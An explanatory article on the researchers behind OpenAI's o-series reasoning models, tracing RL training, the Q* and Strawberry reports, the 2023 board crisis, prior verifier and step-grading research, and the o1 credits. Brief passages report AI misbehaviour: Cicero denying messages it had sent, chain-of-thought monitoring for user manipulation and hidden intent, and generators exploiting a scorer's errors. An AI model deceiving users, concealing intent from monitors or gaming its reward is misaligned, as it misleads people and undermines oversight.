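# The researchers who led OpenAI's o-series reasoning models

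## What reasoning models are, and what was reported about Q* and Strawberry

The o-series is the first line of reasoning models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Reasoning models are language models that learn, through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The series began with o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024, and continued with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The researchers most closely associated with it are Jakub Pachocki (now OpenAI's chief scientist), Szymon Sidor, Jerry Tworek, Łukasz Kaiser, Noam Brown and Hunter Lightman. Reporters began writing about the work ten months before the public could try it, first under the name Q* and then as Strawberry, and much of what is said about its origins still comes from anonymous sources.

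### How a reasoning model works

Engineers first pretrain a language model by feeding a neural network a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting it to better predict what comes next. The network picks up a lot of knowledge this way. It can complete "5 + 6 =", for example, because that sum appears in the text thousands of times. Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project_ gives a harder example, a puzzle about apples changing hands among four people, whose answer is ((5 + 6 − 3 − 3 − 1)/2 + 3 + 7)/3 + 4 = 8. That string probably appears nowhere in the training text, and a model that has to produce the 8 in one step is likely to get it wrong. If the model writes down the intermediate results first, each step is a small, familiar sum, and the model can use the results it has already written. This written working is called a chain of thought.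 Google researchers found in January 2022 that merely prompting a model to work step by step improved its answers.

Unlike prompting alone, reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model practice at being right. The model tries things, and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. With a mathematics problem, roughly, the model writes many attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely.

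OpenAI's launch post for o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the training method only as a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" acting on the chain of thought. It also listed habits the model had acquired, such as correcting its own mistakes and abandoning approaches that weren't working. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI optimises the outcome of the reasoning and has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning itself.

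A longer chain of thought takes more computing because the network has to run again for each additional piece of text. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computing used to train it. The launch post plots o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam against each of these, and accuracy rises steadily in both plots. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so steady gains in accuracy require multiplying the amount of computing each time.

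### The AIME as an example

The exam in those plots was the AIME, a fifteen-problem qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 exams, or 11.1 out of 15 on average. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%. OpenAI reached the highest score, 93%, by generating 1,000 attempts at each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function, related to the verifiers in its earlier research. That is 13.9 problems out of 15, enough to place among the top 500 students in the country.

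| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 | Best of 1,000 by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | no figure given |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | no figure given |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, without the new training. Its 9.3% score comes from the post's appendix; the body gives 12%. Voting raised its score by only about four points, because correct answers were usually too rare to win the vote. Most of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 already appears in the first column, though o1 uses extra test-time compute there too, since a single attempt includes a long chain of thought. The model people could use that September was o1-preview, which scored 44.6%.

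Ranking a model's answers can find a correct one when voting fails. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries. If it makes 1,000 independent tries, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is above 99.99%. The right answer would still get only about ten votes and could easily lose to a common mistake, but a scorer that gives good working a high score can pick it out.

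The same effect appeared in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it had ten hours and 50 submissions per problem, the same limits as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. With 50 submissions chosen at random, it would have scored about 156. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

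AI systems have since largely solved tests of this sort. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder contest than the AIME. Three of the researchers responsible, including Brown, discussed the result in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The o1 figures now matter mainly because they show how large the jump was in 2024.

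### RLSlow

Inside OpenAI the jump came earlier, in mid-2023 by Pachocki's account, when a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. "Szymon and I spent that night at the office," he writes. He says they were trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves within their lifetimes, and wondering how to make others see its significance. They were not thinking about benchmark numbers or products, he says.

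The Szymon in this passage is evidently Szymon Sidor, whom the press had linked with Pachocki since 2023. The account is first-hand, but it is a recollection from three years after the event, in an essay urging caution about AI development, and it includes no scores or description of the experiment.

### The reports of November 2023

None of this was public on Friday, 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pachocki, then director of research, resigned that night. People who spoke to the technology news site The Information said that Sidor also resigned, as did Aleksander Madry, the head of a team evaluating risks from AI. More than 700 employees threatened to leave. Altman had his job back by late Tuesday, and Pachocki and Sidor returned with him, the AI news site The Decoder reported.

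On the Wednesday two news organisations published stories about a secret breakthrough. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) drew on two anonymous sources, who said that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One source described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), in which a new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils. Some at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. Reuters could not verify the model's abilities, but multiple sources confirmed that OpenAI had formed an "AI scientist" team by merging two groups, Code Gen and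 Math Gen, and that the team was working on the reasoning of existing models.

Reuters named none of the researchers behind Q*. The names come from The Information, whose reporter Jon Victor summarised the story in posts at the time. In his account, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, made a research breakthrough earlier in 2023. Within months Sutskever turned to "Superalignment", a new team working on aligning future AI, while others, including Pachocki and Sidor, used the breakthrough to build Q*. Retellings soon blurred these roles, and The Decoder in one place credited Sutskever with developing Q* itself.

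The Information also reported that Sutskever started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021. According to The Decoder's summary, the idea was to give a language model more time and computing to generate an answer, an approach known as test-time compute, in the hope of new academic discoveries. According to the video analysis _Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?_, which paraphrases The Information's story, Kaiser had a key role in GPT-Zero, but that does not mean he helped build Q*.

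The two stories agree fairly well on the model's abilities. The following week, Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information that Q* could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, and called her publication's article "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters's. The timing Victor reported also fits Pachocki's later account of an advance in the first part of 2023 and a working system some months later. But Pachocki's essay mentions neither Sutskever nor GPT-Zero, so the account of Sutskever's contribution still rests on The Information's sources.

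Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name Q*. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) conventionally stands for the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and an asterisk marks the best achievable value. Understanding AI took this as a hint that OpenAI was combining a language model with the kind of search that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used to explore possible moves, ideally with reinforcement learning as well. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, guessed that Q* was an attempt at planning and that OpenAI had hired Brown to work on it. The guess about reinforcement learning was correct, but OpenAI's launch post for o1 doesn't mention an AlphaGo-style search through a tree of possible steps. It describes chains of thought and, for the highest scores, choosing among many finished attempts.

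### The letter and Altman's dismissal

Because of the timing, Q* could seem to be the hidden reason for the board's decision. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when "we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". He did not say what he had seen, and he dated it to "the last couple weeks", months after the RLSlow results. Staff had also argued about safety. At a company meeting after the firing, employees asked Sutskever, a board member, whether it amounted to a coup, The Information reported from a transcript.

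The evidence for the letter is thin. Reuters had not seen a copy, and the staff said to have written it did not respond to the agency. Its two sources presented the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances. The story as first published also said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this in a statement quoted in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), saying that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. The words "precipitated the board's actions" are missing from the version of the Reuters story in circulation two days later.

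A separate source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this was one anonymous person against two. Both accounts could be partly true if staff wrote a letter that never reached the directors.

Better evidence about why the board dismissed Altman came in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Helen Toner, a member of that board, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to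 the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner and Sutskever had their own conduct to defend, but they were speaking on the record about a decision they took part in. The reasons Ortutay and O'Brien report do not include Q*.

However, according to *Jerry Tworek* (2026), an unsigned online summary of an interview he gave in January 2026, Tworek thought the crisis was connected to concerns about this kind of leap in capability, though more complicated than a board being frightened by an AI. The wording is the summariser's, and Tworek was not on the board. Unease about the new results quite possibly affected the mood at OpenAI that autumn. But the claim that a letter about Q* caused the dismissal rests on two anonymous sources, and sworn testimony gives other reasons.

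### From Strawberry to o3

In July 2024, Reuters reported on Strawberry, an OpenAI project to build AI that could plan ahead, solve problems in multiple steps and carry out "deep research" independently. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) relayed the report and described Strawberry as the current version of Q*. The same week, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was internally using a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI able to do the work of a whole organisation. Company leaders had told staff that their systems were at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second, which OpenAI labelled "reasoners".

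OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released o1-preview the same day, in ChatGPT and to selected developers. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's reasons at the time included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of behaviour such as manipulating the user. Pachocki has since said that the main reason was to protect the chain of thought from pressure to look acceptable, and that preventing competitors from training on it was secondary. Altman presented o3 on 20 December 2024, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) covered the announcement that day. OpenAI made o3 generally available in April 2025, alongside the smaller o4-mini.

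Pachocki himself connects RLSlow to reasoning models and to o1-preview in his essay, but he never uses the name Q* there. Equating RLSlow with Q* is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the year, the subject and the two men, Pachocki and Sidor, all match. For Strawberry, the best source is the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which interviewed Brown, Lightman and their colleague Ilge Akkaya on its podcast and introduced them as researchers on Project Strawberry, "which led to the development of o1". The full sequence appears in the episode notes to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), where the hosts write that Tworek worked on Q* before it was Strawberry and before it was o1. Both are interviewers' descriptions of their guests, which are weaker evidence than statements by the guests themselves but much stronger than an anonymous tip. The roles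 of Sutskever and Kaiser, and the claim that Pachocki and Sidor built Q*, still depend on what unnamed people told The Information in 2023.

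## The earlier research behind the o-series, and who did it

Several of the people who built o1 had spent years publishing related research. They had trained systems by reinforcement learning with very large amounts of computing power, built models that check other models' answers, graded solutions one step at a time, and written game-playing programs that search before they act. OpenAI has not published the method it used to train o1, so these papers are the best public evidence of what its researchers already knew how to do. Outsiders have sometimes treated one or another of the papers as a description of that method.

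### Reinforcement learning at scale

Pachocki and Sidor worked together on OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, see only the parts of the map near their own units, and play for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 actions per match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The final win or loss gives very little information about which of those actions mattered.

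In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained a system to play Dota 2 using an existing algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, at a scale few had tried. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The system played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. It earned reward for winning and for smaller things, such as collecting resources. At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors handled nearly three million time steps in each batch. Training lasted ten months and took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 operations.

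On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. The game was simplified, with only 17 of the 117 heroes available, and hand-written rules decided which items OpenAI Five bought.

More computing sped up learning, but less than proportionally. In smaller experiments on the early part of training, training with a batch eight times larger reached the same skill level about two and a half times faster. The paper's authors are listed alphabetically, but its notes on contributions name Pachocki and Sidor as the people who "set research direction". Pachocki now dates OpenAI's belief in computing power to about 2017, when several projects, including self-play and robotics, kept improving as the company scaled them up. OpenAI then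 concentrated on a few directions it expected to scale well.

Tworek came to language models by a similar route. He co-authored OpenAI's 2019 work on a robot hand that learned in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In 2021 he was second author of the paper on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code.

### Verifiers

Unlike a game of Dota 2, which ends with a clear winner, a language model's answer usually comes with no indication of whether it is right. One way round this is to train a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and ten colleagues, including Kaiser and Tworek, tried this at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Kaiser was already well known for co-writing, with seven others, *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design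 on which the GPT models are based. A note in that paper credits him and Aidan Gomez with much of the software behind its experiments.

The team hired people to write GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 6 of the 96 cookies. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of the problems, yet the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), often failed. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was partly because such models produce text piece by piece and had no mechanism for correcting an error once they had made one. Extrapolating from the models they had, they estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need a model of 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve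 80% of the problems.

For their alternative, they briefly trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the worked solutions. The generator wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier to predict those marks. For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

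With this arrangement, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one, a gain roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in size. It required a hundred attempts at every question. The paper, published three years before o1, discusses this tradeoff under the heading "Test Time Compute".

The method had limits that matter for later work. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores very well. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and took this as a sign that verifiers relied on fairly coarse cues. Solutions were marked only on their final answer, so one that reached 6 cookies by bad reasoning went into the training data as correct.

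Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) overturned the estimate of 10^16 parameters by describing a model with 1.3 billion parameters that reached 81.5% on GSM8K with the help of a verifier. Most of the improvement came from practice problems written by GPT-3.5, which raised the model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and the verifier accounted for the rest.

### Process supervision and "Let's Verify Step by Step"

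Outcome supervision marks a solution by its final answer. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, which shows where a solution went wrong. In 2022, researchers led by Jonathan Uesato compared the two on grade-school mathematics and found little difference in final accuracy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4 before its training on human preferences, and with harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Lightman had joined OpenAI from the self-driving company Nuro. The other primary authors were Kosaraju, Yura Burda and Cobbe, and Sutskever was a co-author. Kosaraju and Cobbe had also led the verifier paper.

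Human labellers read solutions the model wrote and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team showed labellers wrong solutions that its current scoring model rated highly, because labels on errors the scorer had missed were the most useful. In a smaller simulation, each label on a solution chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

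The resulting model gives each step a probability of being correct. A solution's score is the product of these:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with three steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.50 scores 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.47, so one doubtful step lowers the score even when the other two are good. Multiplying also counts slightly against long solutions. For example, twenty steps at 0.95 each score 0.36. Scoring by the weakest step alone would avoid that, but it made almost no difference in the tests (77.6%, against 78.2% for multiplying).

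The main result came from 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, the scoring model chose one, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. An outcome-supervised model chose right answers less often, and the gap widened as the number of solutions per problem grew.

One of the problems asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator got it right about once in a thousand tries, or around two times in 1,860. That is far too few to win a majority vote, but the process-supervised model ranked a correct solution first. The model also made mistakes, such as giving a high score to a solution that missed half of the favourable cases in a puzzle about swapping coloured balls.

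The main comparison was not quite fair, because the outcome-supervised model had a different and much larger training set. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which their large process-supervised model replaced the human labellers. It graded the same sets of solutions both by step and by outcome, and small models trained on the step grades did better at every dataset size. The researchers also tested the large models on recent exams, published too late to be in the pretraining data, with 100 solutions per question.

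| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome-supervised model did worse than choosing the most common answer on all three AP exams, which American students take for college credit. The case for using process supervision to pick answers in mathematics was therefore strong.

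OpenAI also presented process supervision as a safety technique. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), rewarding each correct step teaches a model to reason in ways that people approve of. But in this work, Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. They called training it with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out.

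### Searching before acting

Before joining OpenAI, Brown worked on games with hidden information, especially poker. In 2015 his group at Carnegie Mellon University played a bot called Claudico against four leading professionals over 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). Brown (2026) writes in *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford course, that until then the research groups building poker bots had mostly competed to make their models bigger.

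The successor, Libratus, worked out a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then calculated a finer one during play for the situation it faced. In 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. In *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown named this real-time planning as one of the advances that made the win possible. Pluribus, which Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, extended the approach to six-player poker.

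Brown next worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, on Cicero, a system that played the board game Diplomacy. Players in Diplomacy negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. A planning system chose Cicero's intended moves, and a language model with only 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit them. In 2022, Cicero finished in the top 10% of human players, although it occasionally denied sending messages that were still in the chat.

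In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown estimated that letting a program think before acting in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi was like using a model "a thousand to a hundred thousand times bigger". This was a rough spoken estimate with a hundredfold range, but his slides include a chart of the effect in a medium-sized poker game, from a paper he and Sandholm published in 2017.

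None of these search methods carried over directly to language. Libratus could track the 1,326 pairs of cards an opponent might hold, but a game such as Stratego, with its 40 hidden pieces, has far too many possibilities for this approach. AlphaGo's tree search does not work in poker. Even in Cicero, a separate planner did the thinking, and the language model still answered immediately. Brown was already making this complaint about language models in general in February 2023, when he told the AI company Imbue on its podcast that developers were scaling up training while "the inference cost is still fixed" (Imbue, 2023).

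Over a meal in late 2021, Brown told Sutskever that AGI was far off because nobody had a general way for language models to reason. Sutskever replied that it might not be that hard. Brown told Latent Space that he learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had been working on the problem with RL, with some success. Brown's on-the-record account supports press reports that Sutskever started early, though he did not confirm the name GPT-Zero when his interviewer raised it.

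### What is known about how OpenAI trained o1

Team members who have spoken publicly describe something simpler than a combination of all this earlier work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya said that the o1 models "are trained with RL to be able to think". Lightman recalled that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at math, partly by building "various different bespoke systems", and that a model trained with the new method then outscored all of them.

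When the model got stuck, it would write in its chain of thought that something was wrong and go back to look for another way. Lightman had not expected this from a system that only predicts the next piece of text. Cobbe and colleagues had found this ability missing in 2021. Brown said the team had long discussed how to build it in, but when they let the model think for longer as a baseline, backtracking and self-correction appeared "almost emergently".

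Lightman did not say what the bespoke systems were, but they probably included the verifier and step-grading work, since he and his colleagues had been publishing that research on mathematics. If so, o1 mostly surpassed that work rather than applying it.

OpenAI Five has the clearest connection to the o-series. It showed that a simple RL method can achieve a lot with enough computing power, which fits both OpenAI's description of o1's training and the careers of Pachocki and Sidor. But OpenAI Five learned Dota starting from random play, whereas o1 started from a language model that had already learned a great deal. Brown thinks o1's training applied to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have achieved almost nothing.

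Brown's own work contributed a goal more than an algorithm. Lightman remembers that Brown asked several times during the project, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?", and that the results improved each time the team did. According to Brown, many researchers at OpenAI instead saw RL mainly as a way to get more out of limited data, and thought less about test-time compute.

The only documented use of a verifier in the o-series is the learned scoring function that chose among 1,000 answers for o1's best AIME result. OpenAI has not said whether it used anything similar to provide rewards during training.

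Outsiders' accounts and OpenAI's are hardest to reconcile on process supervision. A summary of *Let's Verify Step by Step* from DAIR.AI's online academy, for instance, says that the paper "directly influenced" o1 and o3. That is an easy inference, since the paper came from OpenAI little more than a year before o1-preview and Lightman worked on both. Yet Pachocki's rule is to reward outcomes and leave the reasoning alone. He argues that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its chain of thought if training never judges what is written there. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had praised process supervision for shaping the reasoning until people approved of it. The disagreement is over whether rewarding steps that look good improves the reasoning or only its appearance.

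Rewarding steps also has a practical drawback, because a generator trained to get high scores from a model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on step scores as the main reward. An early, mild case appeared in the verifier paper, where accuracy fell beyond 400 solutions even though the generator was not learning from the scores.

Later research shows that step labels are not necessary. In his Stanford slides, Brown explains RL for reasoning using R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published its method. During training, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong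 one 0.25 below, so everything in the successful attempts becomes more likely, including any passage that identifies a mistake. The answers became longer and more accurate as training went on.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related experiment. A model is rewarded only for its final verdict on whether a solution is right, but it also gets better at checking individual steps. Both results came after o1, so they make an outcome-only training method plausible but don't establish that OpenAI used one.

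Pachocki's statement is the strongest evidence because he leads OpenAI's research, but it does not rule out the use of step labels. He wrote that OpenAI has "strived to maintain" the rule since o1-preview, which allows for lapses. The rule also covers only the supervision of the model's reasoning, so step labels could still have helped to train the scoring function in the AIME test, or to select worked examples for the model to study before RL began. OpenAI has not said whether they did.

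## Who was credited with o1 and o3, and who has since left OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about who built o1 than about how they trained it. Its contributions page for the model lists more than 200 people, from the researchers who laid the groundwork to the staff who tried to make the finished model misbehave. The credits help because people use "led" loosely. It can mean having the first ideas, running the project, holding authority over it as an executive, or doing the research that others built on. Different people did these things, with some overlap.

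### The o1 credits

Seven people appear under research leadership: Pachocki, Tworek, Liam Fedus, Kaiser, Mark Chen, Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Tworek's name has a note, "(overall)", so he is the most likely to have run the project. A separate list of executives has eight names, including Altman, Murati and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Pachocki and Chen are on both lists, so they had a formal role in the research as well as authority over it.

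Brown and Lightman are on neither list. OpenAI names them among 21 "foundational contributors", together with Sutskever, Akkaya, Cobbe and Kosaraju. This is a high credit, since OpenAI put the group at the top of the page, above the leadership, and listed 47 core contributors and 93 other contributors below. The credit also fits what the two men have said about their own work, but it isn't evidence that either of them was in charge. Readers could easily mistake them for o1's leaders because they have explained the model in public interviews.

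OpenAI doesn't define the headings or say what each person did. Each list is alphabetical by first name, so the order doesn't show who contributed more. The credits also don't reflect OpenAI's staff on any one date. They include Sutskever, who had left the company four months before o1-preview came out.

OpenAI credited the safety work separately, naming eight "safety leads". Four of them, Boaz Barak, Eric Wallace, Saachi Jain and Tejal Patwardhan, are also in the research lists, so some of the people responsible for o1's safety also helped build it. Zaremba was one of four internal red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Jonathan Uesato, who had led the 2022 comparison of process and outcome supervision, is listed among those who evaluated o1 for dangerous capabilities.

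All of this concerns o1, and the same list can't be assumed to apply to o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* places Tworek in the core group behind both models and reports that he ran OpenAI's "Reasoning Models" team. He was therefore a leading figure in o3 too, though this doesn't establish how he and the other researchers divided the work. Altman presented o3 to the public, but as chief executive he would have done so regardless of who built it.

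### Who had the first ideas

The credits don't show who thought of the approach. In a 2025 post on his personal blog, Altman wrote that Pachocki, Sidor, Sutskever and Kaiser drove "the initial ideas that led to the reasoning breakthrough". The post was a tribute to Pachocki and Sidor, who he felt had not received enough public credit. He also credited the two with leading the pretraining of GPT-4 and building much of the infrastructure behind OpenAI's later discoveries. He wrote that OpenAI's Dota 2 result came from their scaling up plain RL to see where it would break, when most people thought it didn't scale.

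Altman had reasons to be generous to these two. Both had reportedly sided with him in the board crisis, and in 2025 competitors were trying hard to recruit OpenAI's researchers. His mention of Sutskever is stronger evidence, because Altman had little to gain from crediting a man who had voted to dismiss him and had since founded a rival company.

In the post, Altman also says on the record something close to what The Information's anonymous sources said in 2023 about Sutskever's early part in the work, though he doesn't use the names Q* or GPT-Zero. His account also agrees with Brown's memory of talking with Sutskever in late 2021. Altman doesn't mention Tworek in connection with the first ideas, but that means little because he was praising two colleagues, not listing everyone behind o1.

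Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a much harsher account of Sutskever. On 19 November 2023, two days after Altman's dismissal, he emailed several Microsoft executives his understanding of what had gone wrong. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on the trade news site Indian Television, reprints it.

Scott described two sources of friction between Sutskever and Altman. One was competition for graphics processors between OpenAI's researchers and the side of the company that ran ChatGPT. The other, which Scott called "deeply personal", was Pachocki's success. According to Scott, Pachocki was by then responsible for more of the breakthroughs than Sutskever, his former boss, and Altman had promoted Pachocki to run the main lines of model research. Scott wrote that Pachocki was solving a problem on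 which Sutskever had spent several years "with little or no progress", and that the work had accelerated "in the past few weeks".

Scott didn't name the problem. Reasoning is the most likely candidate because it fits both the reports about GPT-Zero and Pachocki's account of RLSlow. The remark about recent weeks also matches what Altman had said at the San Francisco summit.

The email is good evidence of how Microsoft's leadership understood the crisis that weekend, because Scott wrote it privately and before Musk's lawsuit began. It is weaker evidence of who did what research, because Scott worked for another company, presented the account as "our best understanding" and didn't say who had told him about Pachocki's results.

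Scott wasn't neutral either. Microsoft had committed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial, in which Microsoft was a defendant. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Scott spent part of that same month discussing candidates for a new OpenAI board with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman had at least as much reason as Scott to belittle Sutskever, but he credits Sutskever with some of the first ideas, so the phrase "little or no progress" is probably unfair.

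Sutskever gave his own account under oath on 1 October 2025, in testimony published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In his 52-page memo to the board's independent directors, he had accused Altman of "pitting Jakub against Ilya". When a lawyer for OpenAI asked how Altman had lied in that episode, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

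Scott and Sutskever agree that Pachocki's position had become a source of conflict. Scott blamed Sutskever, who he thought couldn't bear a former subordinate's success, while Sutskever blamed the chief executive for playing two researchers off against each other. In his answer, Sutskever did not dispute the quality of Pachocki's work.

The timing counts against Scott's explanation, at least as the main one. Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and he confirmed this at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His doubts therefore began in November 2022 or earlier, more than six months before RLSlow produced its results. Resentment of those results can't have started the quarrel, though it may have made it worse.

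Sutskever's interests as a witness conflict. He had a failed attempt to remove Altman to justify, and he runs a competitor. But Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported from his trial testimony that he still owned a share of OpenAI, and he said at his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he said the affair had taught him the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". That caution applies less to the episode with Pachocki, because Altman spoke to Sutskever directly.

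The simplest account that fits most of this testimony is that Sutskever pushed for the work early, Pachocki and Sidor got a convincing version running in 2023, and Tworek ran the project that became o1. Kaiser's part is the hardest to describe. Altman names him among the originators, OpenAI lists him as a research leader, and The Information credited him with a key role in GPT-Zero, but none of them says what he did.

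### Pachocki's appointment

On 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Altman told the company that Pachocki had "run many of our most important projects". According to the accompanying biography, Pachocki held a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, had led research at OpenAI since 2017, and had led work on GPT-4 and OpenAI Five as director of research. The biography also credited him with helping to refocus the company on scaling up deep learning, but did not mention reasoning models.

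If Scott's email is right about the earlier promotion, Pachocki already directed much of OpenAI's research before the board crisis, and the new title formalised that role. He still held the post in September 2026, when *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported his call for AI companies to slow down. Sidor stayed at least until August 2025, when he appeared with Pachocki as an OpenAI researcher in the company's podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2025).

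### Where the o1 researchers went

Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He said that company, Safe Superintelligence, exists to do "a new and different kind of research". It had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Altman publicly called his departure from OpenAI "very sad" and promised to finish the mission they had started together.

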